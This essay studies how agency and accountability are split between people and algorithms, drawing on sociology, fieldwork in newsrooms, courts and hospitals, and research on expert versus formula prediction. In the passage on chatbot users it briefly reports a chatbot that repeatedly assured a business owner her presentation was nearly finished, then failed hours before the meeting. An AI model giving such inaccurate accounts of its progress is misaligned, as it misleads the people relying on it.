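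In *Don't throw the Baby out with the Bath school!*, Callon and Latour (1992) respond to the accusation that they are bringing back naturalism, the view that nature settles scientific disputes, and technical determinism, the view that technology determines how people live. They reply that their programme is the only way out of a difficulty that their critics, Collins and Yearley, have created for themselves. Collins and Yearley explain beliefs about nature by what happens in society, but Callon and Latour think society needs explaining just as much as nature does, so neither can be taken as given to explain the other.

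The reply has some force against Collins. *Scientific Rationality and the "Even Stronger Program"* quotes him as writing that a sociologist must treat the natural world "as though it did not affect our perception of it". A researcher who followed a similar rule in the benefits office could explain a sudden rise in refusals only by what officers and managers believed, and would miss the blank wage field that caused it.

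Even so, Collins and Yearley are right that she would have to ask a developer or read the code to find the blank field. Calling the field an actant would not help her find it. But their dilemma gives her no reason to leave the field out. Sociologists rely on other people's expertise all the time, and here she can check what she is told by filling in the missing wages and running the program again. Callon had no comparable way to test a claim about why the larvae failed to attach.

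The anthropologist Lucy Suchman agrees that machines matter but denies that they are interchangeable with people. In 1987 she published a study of people trying to use a photocopier. According to Schrape, even Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, could have trouble with such a simple device. The copier registered only actions that changed its state, such as pressing a button, and missed the users talking, pointing and arguing about what the instructions meant. Users took the next message on the display as a response to what they were trying to do, but it responded only to the button. *Human–Machine Reconfigurations* (2007) concludes that people and machines shape each other, but not in the same way, because people put the arrangements together.

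Suppose a claimant tells the officer that her employer went bankrupt and stopped filing wage records. The officer can decide that the record is wrong. The program has only the record, so it will give the claim the same score whatever she says. The manager can also replace the program, but not the reverse. These differences help explain what the office does, so the view that no difference in kind matters looks false. The rule of method still holds, because Suchman needed to watch both the users and the copier to find out how they differed.

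### Degrees of agency

An alternative is to place people and machines on one scale without assuming that they occupy the same position on it. The German sociologists Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer set out such a scale in *Technik und Handeln* ("Technology and Action") in 2002. They begin by asking who flies tourists to Tenerife. As with Latour's B-52, the pilot is only one of several correct answers. After a crash, investigators use flight recorders to work out how much the pilot, the software and the engines each contributed. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer want sociologists to study the distribution of agency empirically in the same way.

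In one account, action has three levels. At the lowest, to act is to bring about a change. A bank clerk and a cash machine both count out money, and at this level it makes no difference which of them does it. At the middle level, the person or machine could also have acted differently. If a customer changes her mind and asks for less money in small notes, the clerk can oblige, but a simple cash machine carries on with its program. At the highest level, people use words for intentions, such as "wants" and "plans", to control or interpret the behaviour.

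They also distinguish degrees within each level:

| Level | Lower degree | Higher degree |
|---|---|---|
| Causing a change | A brief disturbance | A lasting reorganisation |
| Being able to do otherwise | A choice among a few fixed options | Generating new options |
| Intentions | Others attribute simple aims | Complex intentions control the behaviour |

The benefits program causes changes and can mark a claim in either of two ways. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer would put such if–else rules near the bottom of the middle level, where they also put formally regulated office procedure. Even a very imaginative officer can use little of her imagination if she has 90 seconds for each file and needs a supervisor's signature for every override. So the scale can show how much agency an office leaves its staff, as well as how much its software has.

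The middle level is unclear about what it means to be able to do otherwise. When we say that a person could have done otherwise, we often mean in the very same circumstances. The benefits program would have marked the claim differently only if the claim, the model or the threshold had been different. If responding differently to a different input is enough, a thermostat also qualifies. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer mean the ability to respond to new situations and to change one's own behaviour, so that others can't easily predict it. This is clearer, but it makes the level depend partly on how well an observer understands the system. The developer may be able to fully predict a mark that the officer can't predict at all.

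At the highest level, Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer want to study how people use words such as "intends", without claiming that a machine has conscious wishes. They observe that we also infer other people's intentions from outward signs. In 2002 they could already point to *BDI agents*, programs whose designers organise them around "beliefs", "desires" and "intentions". These terms are part of how the software runs, not just a convenient way to describe it.

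Schrape doubts that this covers everything people do. He adds "cognitive transfer", the capacity to carry experience from one part of life into another. John Boyd Dunlop had worked with rubber as a veterinarian before he developed the air-filled bicycle tyre, and the secretary Bette Nesmith Graham drew on her experience as an amateur painter when she invented correction fluid. Schrape wrote in March 2025 that AI systems still lacked the breadth of experience and social connections that such transfers require.

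His examples are of rare inventions, and most benefit decisions need nothing of the kind. But an officer who understands an odd payslip because she once worked in a restaurant is transferring knowledge from one job to another on a small scale, and the office may depend on many such transfers. Each system needs to be tested, case by case, to see whether it can do the same. It would be a mistake to treat a judgment about the AI of early 2025 as a permanent limit.

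Claims about degrees of agency are more informative than calling everything an actant, and they avoid Suchman's objection because they allow for the differences she describes. But they do not identify who acted in a given case. Even if the officer, with her 90 seconds, and the program both rank low within the middle level, she signed the letter and her manager can ask her why.

### Control without accountability

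The anthropologists N. J. Enfield and Paul Kockelman divide agency into flexibility and accountability in their collection *Distributed Agency* (2017). Flexibility includes *control*, which is carrying out a behaviour or holding it back; *composition*, which is working out what the behaviour will be and what it is for; and *anticipation* of how others will respond. *Accountability* concerns how others may evaluate the behaviour, and what rights and duties come with it.

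One person often holds all of these parts, as when she writes and sends her own letter. But a press officer may read out a statement that an aide wrote and that commits a minister, who will have to answer for it. Each of the three has a different part in the statement, so it would be pointless to argue about which of them really made it.

The parts move when the benefits office changes its procedure. Suppose it considers three arrangements:

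| Part of agency | Officer works without the program | Officer reviews the program's mark | Program refuses high scorers automatically |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | The officer | The officer, within the time she has | The program, until a manager stops it |
| Composition | The officer, under the law | Developers and manager choose what looks suspicious; the officer chooses the reasons for refusal | Developers and manager |
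| Anticipation | The officer, from the file | Developers estimate the error rate; the officer considers this claimant | Developers estimate the error rate; nobody considers this claimant |
| Accountability | The officer and the office | The officer and the office | The office, and anyone it assigns to explain the refusal |

Control and accountability are the same in the first two arrangements, and an organisation chart would show no difference between them. But in the second, the officer does less of the composition, because developers and a manager decide which features of a claim to treat as suspicious. In the third arrangement, nobody who anticipates what a refusal will do to a particular claimant can stop it.

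A reader can accept this claim and use the table while holding that only people are ever accountable, or that the law should change this. Accountability can also reasonably be seen as other people's response to agency rather than a part of it. The owner of a dog that bites a visitor, for example, may have to pay, though she did not do the biting. The table would be just as useful on this view, with its last row under a different heading. The important step is to check who holds each part, because an officer can be answerable for a refusal she had little control over.

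Of the four claims, this one best answers the claimant's question about who refused her. She could use Hutchins's account to trace how a wrong wage figure reached the letter, and Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer's scale to see how much discretion the officer had, but she could not learn from either whom to ask for a different decision.

### AI agents that plan and use tools

The benefits program can only score a claim. *Socio-technical aspects of Agentic AI* (Donta, Saleh and colleagues, 2026) uses "agentic AI" for systems that plan and carry out many steps towards a goal with little or no human input. Suppose the office replaces its program with such an agent, built on a language model, and instructs it to establish whether each claimant is entitled to payment. The agent detects that three months of wages are missing, searches the register of companies and finds that the employer has closed.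 It writes to the claimant for bank statements, reads them and drafts a decision for the officer to approve.

On the lowest of Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer's levels, the agent causes more lasting changes than a mark does, because it sends letters and alters files. It also ranks higher on the middle level, because nobody listed "search the register of companies" among its options and it might try something else on another claim. This narrows the gap that Suchman found between the copier and its users, because the agent can look for information missing from its input. People still decide which registers it may search and whether it may write to anyone.

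Whether the agent belongs on the highest level depends on what its written plan does. Suppose it writes "I should check whether the employer still exists" before it opens the register. The developers could delete this line and see whether the agent still opens the register. If it doesn't, the vocabulary of intentions is helping to control its behaviour, as in the BDI agents of 2002. If it does, the line may be only a commentary. Neither result would show that the agent is conscious of a purpose.

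So an agent of this kind can take over most of the control and much of the composition, but this does not make it accountable. The officer cannot usefully reprimand it, and a claimant who wants compensation must seek it from a person or an organisation.

Rammert (2008), in *Where the action is*, described actions split up and delegated to many cooperating software agents that work behind the scenes. Developers now arrange AI agents in this way and give them familiar names such as "manager" and "reviewer". Liu (2026), in *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI*, calls such a collective a "partial organizational analogue". It divides up work, follows routines and passes results from one stage to the next as an office does, but trust, employment and moral responsibility do not hold it together. A reviewing agent does its job because of its instructions and permissions, and has no professional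 reputation to protect. Liu therefore keeps accountability with people, with lawyers answering for advice that agents helped to prepare and engineers for the software they release.

Liu compared seven ways of organising agents in a simulation of 8,000 tasks and examined records of real language models working on software repair, legal review and other jobs. Arrangements that imitated human teams often did worse when they added handoffs that lost information, or discussions among agents that made the same errors. Arrangements did better when the agents shared a lasting record of the task or adapted their organisation to it.

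The result fits Hutchins's account of the cockpit rather well. The speed card lists the aircraft's weight along with the speeds, so the second pilot can check both a speed and the reason for it. If an agent passes on only a summary, such as "income not verified", the next agent or the officer has nothing to check. Repeating the review may not help either. If each agent misses a faulty wage record 10% of the time, three independent reviewers would all miss it in one case out of 1,000, but three copies of the same model with the same blind spot could all miss it in 100 cases out of 1,000.

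A simulation works out what follows from its designer's assumptions, and neither it nor the records of model runs can show how agents perform among the staff of a real office. Liu's measure of efficiency also multiplies quality by the probability of success and divides the result by one plus a weighted cost, which includes the burden of passing information between agents. Suppose two arrangements both have a quality of 0.8 and a success rate of 0.9, which multiply to 0.72. If their weighted costs are 0.2 and 0.5, they score 0.60 and 0.48, though their work is equally good. That may be the right measure for a manager with a budget, but it penalises handoffs even when they do no harm to the result.

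Working with an algorithm can also affect users' sense of their own ability to act. Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, studied 51 daily users of AI chatbots in the United States, Germany and Singapore between April and June 2025, using diaries, interviews and visits to homes and offices. Participants most often reported becoming more capable. They described finishing tasks faster, thinking more clearly, and managing their feelings and relationships. Some felt better able to deal with institutions. The parent of an autistic child, for example, could now judge whether clinicians were worth their fees.

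Errors did little to deter participants who felt this way. One business owner received repeated assurances from a chatbot that her investor presentation was nearly finished, but the chatbot failed ten hours before the meeting. She made the presentation herself and kept using the chatbot because she thought it had helped her with larger matters, including leaving a religious cult. Others worried about losing abilities. One man who had caught himself wanting to ask a chatbot to do a simple sum told himself he was "getting dumb".

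Beacock and colleagues recruited people who already used chatbots every day, so anyone who had given up after a serious error was unlikely to be included. The study therefore can't show how often errors drive people away. Four of its nine authors worked for Google, which has its own chatbot, though the team stresses that people who feel more capable may not gain any lasting ability.

They also separate this general feeling of capability from the sense of controlling a particular action and its consequences. The two could easily differ in the benefits office. An officer whose agent prepares 40 decisions a day, when she used to manage 15, may feel more effective than ever, even if the agent now selects the evidence she sees. Asking her how much control she has would not reveal the agent's influence, but the office could test for it by giving her some of the same claims with the full evidence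 and without the agent's draft, then counting how many she decides differently.

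## What do workers do with algorithmic outputs?

An officer may hardly notice how much she adds to a program's output. The sociologist Harry Collins explained why in *Artificial Experts* (1990), using the example of a pocket calculator. A man who is 5 feet 9 inches tall has to give his height in centimetres. He converts the feet to inches in his head, types 69 × 2.54 and reads 175.26 on the display. He writes down 175, because he knows it makes no sense to give a person's height to a tenth of a millimetre. Then he says the calculator worked it out. Collins calls this *repair*. People correct and interpret a machine's output so smoothly that they credit the machine with the result.

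The example shows why users' own accounts of how well a machine works can be unreliable. They may unintentionally leave out their own contribution, even if the machine does what most people would find the hardest part, as the calculator did with the multiplication. Researchers therefore need to watch people work, and have done so in newsrooms, courts, hospitals and a small investment company. They have seen people interpret outputs, check them, add context that the program lacked, negotiate with colleagues about them, and ignore them. Even ignoring an output can take work, because the person may have to open it first and still has to reach a decision.

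### Ignoring and gaming the numbers

Angèle Christin, a sociologist at Stanford, observed three newsrooms in Paris and two in New York between 2011 and 2015. From 2015 she also gathered material on three criminal courts in the United States and one in France, according to Stanford News' *Stanford scholar analyzes responses to algorithms in journalism, criminal justice* (2017). The newsrooms used programs such as Chartbeat, which counts an article's visitors and how long they stay. Managers had the software installed on every computer and urged writers to check their numbers. In some newsrooms the writers did not open it, and a few avoided it on principle. One told Christin that the statistics were "kind of stressful".

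Many judges and prosecutors did not use the courts' tools for estimating how likely a defendant is to reoffend or miss a hearing. A former prosecutor preferred "to look at actual behaviors" and considered the data behind the scores controversial.

Christin describes three ways people kept such tools from affecting their work. *Foot-dragging* means leaving a tool unused without openly refusing it, *gaming* means manipulating its inputs or outputs, and *open criticism* means attacking its data or methods. Gaming is the hardest to detect afterwards. Suppose an officer in the benefits office believes a claimant is honest and enters an odd payment under a different heading, which lowers the score from 72 to 68. The program now marks the claim "pay" and the officer pays it, so the records show that the officer followed the program when the officer had in fact overridden it.

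La Vie des idées (2021), a French magazine of ideas, reports that the journalists Christin met valued their colleagues' opinion of an article over its traffic figures. It also describes a news outlet that used audience figures to make decisions affecting its economic future, because the numbers made those decisions look neutral and so harder to contest. Professional pride alone does not seem to explain this difference. People may ignore a number when they feel able to judge for themselves, but use the same kind of number when they need to protect a decision from criticism.

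Judges have a related worry. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), which examines pretrial release decisions in American criminal courts, starts from the problem that a score can misrepresent a defendant's risk. People may then lose faith in both the score and the judge who relied on it.

Workers sometimes ignore algorithmic outputs for reasons other than distrust. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) finds that judges in Pennsylvania overwhelmingly ignore the recommendations of a sentencing tool that the state introduced in 2020, and argues that individual judges' distrust of such tools cannot explain this. The reason workers ignore a tool affects which remedies would work. For example, if officers in a benefits office ignored a score because it appeared on a second screen that took 20 seconds to load, a course on the model's accuracy would not change their behaviour.

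Christin's evidence is stronger for the newsrooms, where she could see which programs people had open, than for the courts, where she could not observe a judge's reasoning. A judge can sincerely say she disregarded the words "high risk" even if seeing them made her read the rest of the file more suspiciously.

### Questioning a scan

Professionals who open an algorithm's result may still not use it. In *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) studied three departments of a large American teaching hospital. Over ten months from January 2019, they spent more than 500 hours observing 40 radiologists and took notes on more than 1,000 cases. They also conducted 33 interviews.

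Each of the three departments had its own AI tool. All the tools used neural networks, had good published results and gave no reasons for their outputs. Radiologists had to form their own opinion before they looked at the tool's output, and in every department the two usually differed. Yet only the department that diagnosed lung cancer regularly used its tool's output.

Radiologists who specialise in lungs search CT scans, which show the chest in thin slices, for small white spots called nodules. Their tool circled anything it classified as a nodule. When it circled a spot they had not noted, they would zoom in, scroll through the neighbouring slices, change the contrast and look up the patient's earlier scans. One radiologist found three unexpected circles, examined each in this way, rejected one and added the other two to his diagnosis. When the results failed to load, another radiologist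 set the case aside and messaged, then telephoned, a technician to get them.

Lebovitz and colleagues use the term *AI interrogation practices* for what experts do to relate a tool's output to their own knowledge. The radiologists never learned why the tool had circled a particular spot, but they could make a decision once they knew whether they agreed with it.

The breast specialists saw more than 100 patients a day and spent less than three minutes on each case. Their tool also marked exact places on the image, but many of the marks were on calcium deposits the specialists considered harmless. They usually glanced at a mark and dismissed it, and one described this as blowing the results off.

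In the third department, radiologists estimated the maturity of children's bones by comparing an X-ray of the hand with a textbook that has one standard image for each year of age. The tool gave answers such as "11 years 8 months", which were more precise than the textbook could support. When the tool disagreed with them, the radiologists could only check the same X-ray against the same textbook again, and they rarely changed their minds. According to published work, the underlying algorithm could produce a map of the areas that had most influenced its answer, but the hospital had not installed this feature.

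Lebovitz and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for the difference: whether the tool reduced the radiologists' uncertainty, how much time they had, and how much their other equipment allowed them to investigate. Three departments are too few to separate these. The breast specialists were short of time but also thought poorly of their tool, and the bone-age specialists had little to investigate with but also found the task fairly easy. The comparison does rule out attitudes to AI and seniority as simple explanations, since attitudes were positive in all three departments and senior and junior radiologists used the tools in similar ways. A result that points to a particular place also seems insufficient by itself to explain the difference, since the breast tool provided one too.

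The researchers call the lung department's practice "engaged augmentation" and describe the other two as cases of unengaged "augmentation", which they consider much closer to automation. The comparison with automation fits a radiologist who accepts a result without thinking, but not one who dismisses every result, because she works much as she would without the tool, only more slowly. Some dismissals were also thoughtful. One breast specialist disregarded a mark because she had seen the same mass in images from a couple of years earlier, though someone watching her for a few seconds could have mistaken her judgment for indifference.

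### Nurses who carried the warnings

A radiologist can accept or reject a result at her own desk, but staff using the Sepsis Watch system at Duke University Hospital had to take the result to somebody else. The system estimates how likely a patient is to develop sepsis within the next four hours. Sepsis is a deadly complication of infection that doctors can treat but often struggle to recognise early. *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* reports that the developers built the model from 42,000 hospital stays and 32 million data points, and that it updates its estimates every hour. The emergency department receives about 80,000 visits a year, too many for doctors to keep recalculating these estimates by hand.

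Nurses from the hospital's rapid response team passed the system's warnings to doctors in the emergency department. Some doctors were indifferent or suspicious, and asked why the system had flagged a particular patient. Dina Sarro, one of the nurses, said in the magazine article *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*, "I wouldn't have a good answer because it's based on an algorithm."

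She and her colleagues worked around this by using what they knew of the team's schedules, as Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair* describes, and by thinking carefully about how to tell a doctor about a score. The nurses also developed routines that made the warnings more acceptable. Elish and Watkins, who studied the system for two years (PS News, 2023), write in *Repairing Innovation* that much of this work involved managing professional hierarchies and other people's feelings.

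Elish and Watkins call what the nurses did "repair work", but they mean something different from Collins. Collins's man with the calculator repairs an output by rounding it, and overlooks his own contribution. The nurses repaired working relationships that the new system had disturbed. Even an accurate warning could require this kind of repair, because a nurse was now telling a doctor to look again at the doctor's own patient on grounds that neither of them could inspect. The nurses knew very well what they were doing, but Elish and Watkins argue that other people failed to see or value it.

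Elish had followed the tool's development for *The Stakes of Uncertainty* (Elish, 2018) and co-wrote *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019) with people who built the tool. This involvement probably gave her better access, though it may also have made her more sympathetic to the project. The developers' own report, *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*, supports her main point by acknowledging that the hospital had to invest heavily in defining roles, building trust and training frontline staff.

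Comparing the nurses with Christin's judges suggests that workers' positions help determine what they do with an output. A judge can leave a risk score unread because the decision is hers, but a nurse who believes a warning has to persuade the doctor, and one who doubts it has to decide whether passing it on is worth using up some of the doctor's patience. Emotions also play a part. *The Role of Affective Labour in Expertise*, which discusses nurses working with or "around" a prediction algorithm, argues that feelings about a subject guide how people become expert in it.

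### Where the rules run out

Pääkkönen, Nelimarkka and colleagues (2020) argue in *Bureaucracy as a Lens for Analyzing and Designing Algorithmic Systems* that if a manager automated a decision completely, human discretion would move to another part of the system. They borrow the idea from the French sociologist Michel Crozier, who studied a state-owned industrial monopoly. Its rules covered almost everything except when a machine would break down. Only the maintenance workers could mend the machines, so they could largely decide how and when to do it, which gave them power that did not appear in the official hierarchy.

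Applied to algorithms, the theory predicts that discretion will be concentrated where the procedure requires someone's judgment. Pääkkönen and colleagues illustrate this with a system in Los Angeles that used survey answers to rank homeless people by need and match them with housing. No official chose who came first, but staff had to record the answers, and different agencies had different ideas about how to do it. Staff judged the same applicants differently, partly on the applicants' attitude. Similarly, in the benefits office, a clerk who has to record a payslip as "missing" or "late" may influence a refusal more than the officer who signs it.

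Their other example of full automation is less favourable to the theory. On crowdwork platforms, where people do small online tasks for pay, software accepts or rejects the work by fixed criteria. Workers don't know exactly what will pass, so they compare notes through informal channels. This extra work gives them hardly any power, because they cannot override a rejection. Pääkkönen and colleagues recognise that automation can burden people in this way. Crozier's mechanics were powerful because the factory depended on them to resolve the uncertainty, whereas the platform does not depend on any particular worker in the same way.

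The essay contains no original fieldwork. It draws on other researchers' studies, selected to illustrate its argument, so it shows how the theory could explain their findings but doesn't test it. A researcher could test the theory by predicting, before an office automates a decision, which staff will gain discretion, and returning a year later to check.

A Danish study comes closer to showing such a shift as it happened. Dahlman, Gulbrandsen and Just (2021), in *Algorithms as organizational figuration*, followed a start-up with eight staff from April to December 2018. One of the researchers attended 31 meetings and workshops, conducted 11 interviews and had access to internal documents. The start-up, which they call SusPens, offered sustainable pension investments. Its algorithm compared the names of companies in an investment portfolio with lists of firms involved in fossil fuels, weapons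 or tobacco.

Matching firms is difficult because the same firm may appear under several names and different firms under similar ones. Around the time of the public launch, the algorithm achieved a 100% match in a test. The developers then ran another test and found that some of the matches were false. Staff said that the algorithm had been "cheating"; put more plainly, the first test had failed to catch the false matches.

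The company told customers that automation made its screening cheaper than that of competitors who did it by hand, but its chief investment officer was checking the matches himself. He said this produced a "more than 100% solution" but took much more of his time, and he hoped eventually to replace the checks with a disclaimer about a very small number of mistakes. This is repair as Collins describes it, except that people inside the company could see it and customers couldn't. The algorithm also influenced the company's purpose. One employee had joined because she wanted pensions to do good in many ways, and she noticed the product increasingly focusing on climate, which was easier to measure than human rights.

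Dahlman and colleagues conclude that an algorithm can only be understood through its changing relations with the people and things around it. The investment officer's checks support a more modest conclusion that is more useful to a buyer. Anyone who wants to know how well the screening works should ask whether the accuracy figure describes the program's matches before or after the officer corrects them.

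More recent fieldwork has found similar labour in dementia care. *Caring for intelligent machines*, an ethnography Rubini and Miele presented in 2026, describes care workers who keep an AI-based remote monitoring system running by calibrating it, finding workarounds and coordinating with one another. Like the investment officer, they do this as part of using the system every day, long after its developers might have considered it finished.

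### Drafts instead of scores

These studies concern tools that produce scores, marks, matches or alerts. Generative AI produces text, which gives workers different things to repair. An officer can only follow or override the mark "investigate", but she can rewrite any part of a letter. Suppose a language model drafts a refusal that tells a claimant "you failed to declare your wages", and the officer changes this to "we could not find a record of your wages". Her edit withdraws an accusation that the evidence did not support, but no system would count it as an override because the decision is the same.

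Conversely, an officer may correct a date in the first line of a draft letter and leave the other 300 words unread, and the edit will then look like careful review. To find out how carefully she read, a researcher would have to compare the drafts with the letters sent and also sit beside her while she worked.

It is less clear whether people credit a chatbot with work they did themselves, as the man does with his calculator. Collins's account applies best to corrections too small to notice, such as when a fluent writer fixes a clumsy sentence as she reads. It applies less well to outright failures, such as when the chatbot left a business owner to make her own investor presentation.

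### What the records leave out

Most of this work would leave little trace in an organisation's files. The benefits office might record it as follows:

| Kind of work | What an officer might do | What the file would show |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreting | Takes a score of 72 to mean an unusual payslip rather than probable fraud | The score and her decision |
| Checking | Compares the wage record with a bank statement | At most, a longer time spent on the claim |
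| Adding context | Remembers that the employer closed in March | An override, perhaps with "ok" in the text box |
| Negotiating | Persuades an investigator to look at a claim early | An earlier date |
| Ignoring | Decides as if there were no mark | Agreement, whenever the mark happens to match her decision |

Workers' decisions can often match a program's outputs even when they ignore them. Suppose a program marks 8% of claims "investigate" and the rest "pay". An officer who never looks at the marks also investigates 8% of claims, and her choices are unrelated to the program's. Her decision and the program's mark will both be "pay" for about 84.6% of claims and "investigate" for another 0.6%, so they will agree about 85% of the time. A manager who had only the agreement rate might conclude that she relied heavily on the program.

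Observation can correct that mistake, but it cannot establish whether the officer's work made the decisions more accurate. Suppose two officers each examine 100 claims marked "investigate", make the same careful phone calls and clear 40. One clears 35 honest claimants and 5 fraudulent ones, and the other clears 15 honest and 25 fraudulent. A researcher sitting beside them would see the same diligence in both. To measure the effect of their overrides, she would need a different kind of research that tracked how all the claims turned out, including those the officers did not clear. She would also miss any error that the officers missed, a serious gap because people often fail to notice what an automated system does not flag.

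Lebovitz and colleagues say that, without full information about patients' later health, it is unclear whether the breast specialists were right to ignore their tool. In one case, a radiologist called a patient back for more images because of an area that the tool had not marked. A colleague examined the new images and judged the area benign. The tool may therefore have been right, and the patient may have worried for a week unnecessarily, but the second radiologist's opinion was also a judgment, and nobody yet knew what would happen to the patient.

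Disagreement isn't a measure of error either. In published tests, the bone-age tool had matched radiologists' verdicts of "normal" or "abnormal" in more than 95% of cases, but at the hospital it usually gave a different age from theirs. Both findings can be true. For example, one radiologist estimated a boy's bone age at between 8 and 9, and the tool estimated it at close to 10. Depending on his actual age, both estimates could fall within the normal range, so the verdict on his growth would be the same.

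## When could human judgment improve on an algorithm at all?

Lebovitz and colleagues lacked evidence comparing experts' predictions with later outcomes. Psychologists were collecting such evidence long before hospitals had AI tools. They usually compared the experts with a simple formula, and the formula usually did at least as well.

### Experts and formulas

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies in which experts and a formula predicted the same outcomes, such as whether a prisoner would reoffend or a student would do well. He found hardly any in which the experts were more accurate.

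Meehl returned to the subject decades later with Grove in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. They define the *clinical* method as one in which a person thinks the facts over informally, perhaps with colleagues, and reaches a judgment. The *mechanical* method combines the facts by a fixed procedure, such as an equation, though some of those facts may be human judgments, such as an interviewer's rating. Across 136 studies, the mechanical method was almost always at least as accurate as the clinical one.

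Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, found a modest average advantage of about 10% for the mechanical method in studies of human health and behaviour. The mechanical method did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, so it had no substantial lead in more than half. Even when the two methods tie, a manager may prefer an equation because it costs much less to run than a meeting of experts.

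Another American psychologist, Robyn Dawes, argued in 1979 that even a crude formula is often good enough. Statisticians normally choose the weight of each fact so that the formula best fits past cases. Dawes reported that formulas with equal or even random weights tended to beat experts, as long as each fact counted in the right direction. In the benefits office, such a formula might give a claim one point for a missing wage record, one for a new bank account and one for working hours that do not match the employer's figures. The office would investigate every claim with two or more points.

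Experts are good at choosing which facts to count, but less good at combining them consistently. A formula always gives the same result for the same facts. Eren and Mocan (2018) found that judges gave young offenders longer sentences after Louisiana State University's football team unexpectedly lost. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, cite this as an example of noise in human decisions.

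Most of these comparisons show which method is more accurate on its own. But an office that already has a program needs to know whether an officer's judgment would improve its answers. She could be less accurate than the program overall and still be right about many of the claims it gets wrong.

### A broken leg

Meehl himself described a case in which a person should overrule a formula. Suppose an equation gives a high probability that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, and then we learn that he has just broken his leg. The equation doesn't account for broken legs, so a sensible person would disregard its prediction.

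The example works because the fact is rare and decisive. If professors often broke their legs, a statistician could add broken legs to the equation. And if the professor had only a sore knee, he might well go anyway. In the benefits office, if the tax authority writes that it recorded another person's wages under the claimant's number, that fact is also rare and decisive. A claimant's honest manner on the telephone is closer to the sore knee, though an officer who has just spoken to him may find it hard to tell the difference.

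A broken leg is an extreme example of *private information*, meaning something the person knows about a case and the algorithm does not. A person may also have a *different skill* and draw a better conclusion from the same facts. In *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025) trace the possible gains from combining people and AI to these two sources, which they call information asymmetry and capability asymmetry. A radiologist who talks to the patient has information that is not in the scan. People can also learn some tasks from a few examples, whereas a model may need a great many. The algorithm can have either advantage too. A car's sensors may detect things its driver can't see, and software can pick up very small variations in data.

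Hemmer and colleagues tested each source in a separate experiment. In the first, an AI model estimated house prices from a table of data. Participants saw its estimate and a photograph of the house, but the model was not given the photograph. In the second, people and models classified the same images but differed in ability. In both experiments, people and the model together did better than either alone.

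A better program could remove an officer's advantage in skill without any new data, but an advantage in information lasts until somebody records the missing fact in a form the program can use.

### Does her judgment add anything?

The condition for a possible gain can be stated exactly. Let *Y* be the outcome, such as whether a claim is fraudulent, *X* the data that the algorithm has about the claim, and *H* the officer's judgment. *H* can help only if it still predicts *Y* once *X* is known. In symbols, it is useless if

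P(*Y* | *X*, *H*) = P(*Y* | *X*)

for every claim, because the probability of fraud given the data is then the same whatever the officer thinks.

Suppose 200 claims have identical data and 40 of them are fraudulent. If the office counts every error equally, the program does best to mark them all "pay", which is right for 160. An officer then reads the files and suspects 50 of the claimants. What her suspicion is worth depends on where the 40 frauds are:

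| Frauds among the 50 she suspects | Frauds among the other 150 | Correct decisions if the office investigates the 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 130 |
| 20 | 20 | 150 |
| 30 | 10 | 170 |

In the first row, the rate of fraud is 20% both among the people she suspects and among the rest, so her suspicion carries no information. In the second, it is 40% among those she suspects and about 13% among the rest. Her suspicion is informative here, but the office would still make ten more errors by acting on it, because most of the people she suspects are honest. Following her beats the program only in the third row. The condition is necessary for a gain but does not guarantee one.

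What an officer's passing the test shows also depends on the choice of *X*. If *X* is all the data the program could use, she passes only if she has private information, because a perfect program could reproduce any skill she applies to the same data. If *X* is just the program's own score, she may also pass because she reads the data better than this program does.

Alur and colleagues devised a simple test for such a contribution, using pairs of cases whose data are identical. Suppose an officer investigated one of two such claims and paid the other, and the first turned out to be fraudulent and the second sound. Swapping her decisions would have made both wrong. An officer who relied only on the data would be just as likely to make the swapped decisions. The researchers therefore toss a coin for each pair to decide whether to swap the two decisions, count the errors in the resulting set,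 and repeat this many times. If the real decisions contain fewer errors than almost all of the shuffled sets, the expert must have been using something outside the data.

They applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to the emergency departments of three hospitals with bleeding in the stomach or bowel. Physicians had to decide whether to admit each patient. The Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard risk score for such bleeding, adds up points for measurements such as pulse, blood pressure and haemoglobin. If the hospitals had admitted everyone with a score above 7, they would have made the right decision for 79% of patients, compared with 55% for the physicians.

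Alur and colleagues found evidence that physicians used information the score left out, even though a manager looking only at accuracy might have automated the decision. They matched 1,000 pairs of patients who were identical on all nine facts behind the score. Swapping the physicians' decisions within a pair would have increased the errors in 42 pairs and reduced them in only 2. If the physicians had used no extra information, we would expect about 22 pairs each way. In the other 956 pairs the swap made no difference, usually because the physicians had treated both patients alike or the two outcomes were the same.

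The physicians therefore knew something that no algorithm could extract from those nine facts. They may, for instance, have asked patients about blood thinners, which can make bleeding worse but do not count towards the score. A program that also had a list of each patient's medicines might match the physicians. The result is strong evidence that the physicians had useful information, but with only 44 informative pairs in 1,000, we can infer little about how many decisions that information could improve.

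Exact matches between cases are rare when the data are as detailed as an X-ray. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, therefore look for groups of cases that no algorithm of a chosen type can usefully tell apart. Within each group, they check whether the expert's judgment still predicts the outcome, and use it if it does. In diagnosing a collapsed lung from X-rays, physicians were no more accurate than the algorithms on average, but their judgment could improve the predictions for nearly 30% of patients, and the researchers could identify those patients in advance. The method can detect such an improvement, but it cannot show whether the physician knew something about the patient or just read the image in a way that none of those algorithms could.

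### Predicting one's own taste

People probably have the most private information when they predict their own reactions. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *You Know What You Will Like*, studied members of MovieLens, a non-commercial website that recommends films. From March 2023 to May 2024, the site asked members to predict how they would rate particular films they said they had not seen. In 551 cases, a member rated the film at least a day after making the prediction.

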